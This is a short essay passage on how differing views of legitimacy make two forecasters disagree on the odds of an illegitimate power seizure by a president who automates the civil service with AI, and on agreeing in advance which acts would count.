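Two people who expect the same events can still disagree about how likely an illegitimate seizure of power is, because they have different views of legitimacy. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that a president will automate most of the civil service and make it follow his directives. One values officials' ability to refuse orders and would call this an illegitimate seizure of power in half of those cases, which puts the chance of one by this route at 5%. The other gives more weight to the president's election and would call it illegitimate in only a tenth of them, which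 puts the chance at 1%.

They could reduce the gap by agreeing in advance which acts would count, such as disobeying a final court order, postponing an election or using AI to spy on the opposition. This would be easiest before either knew which party would hold the presidency when AI became capable enough to replace the officials.
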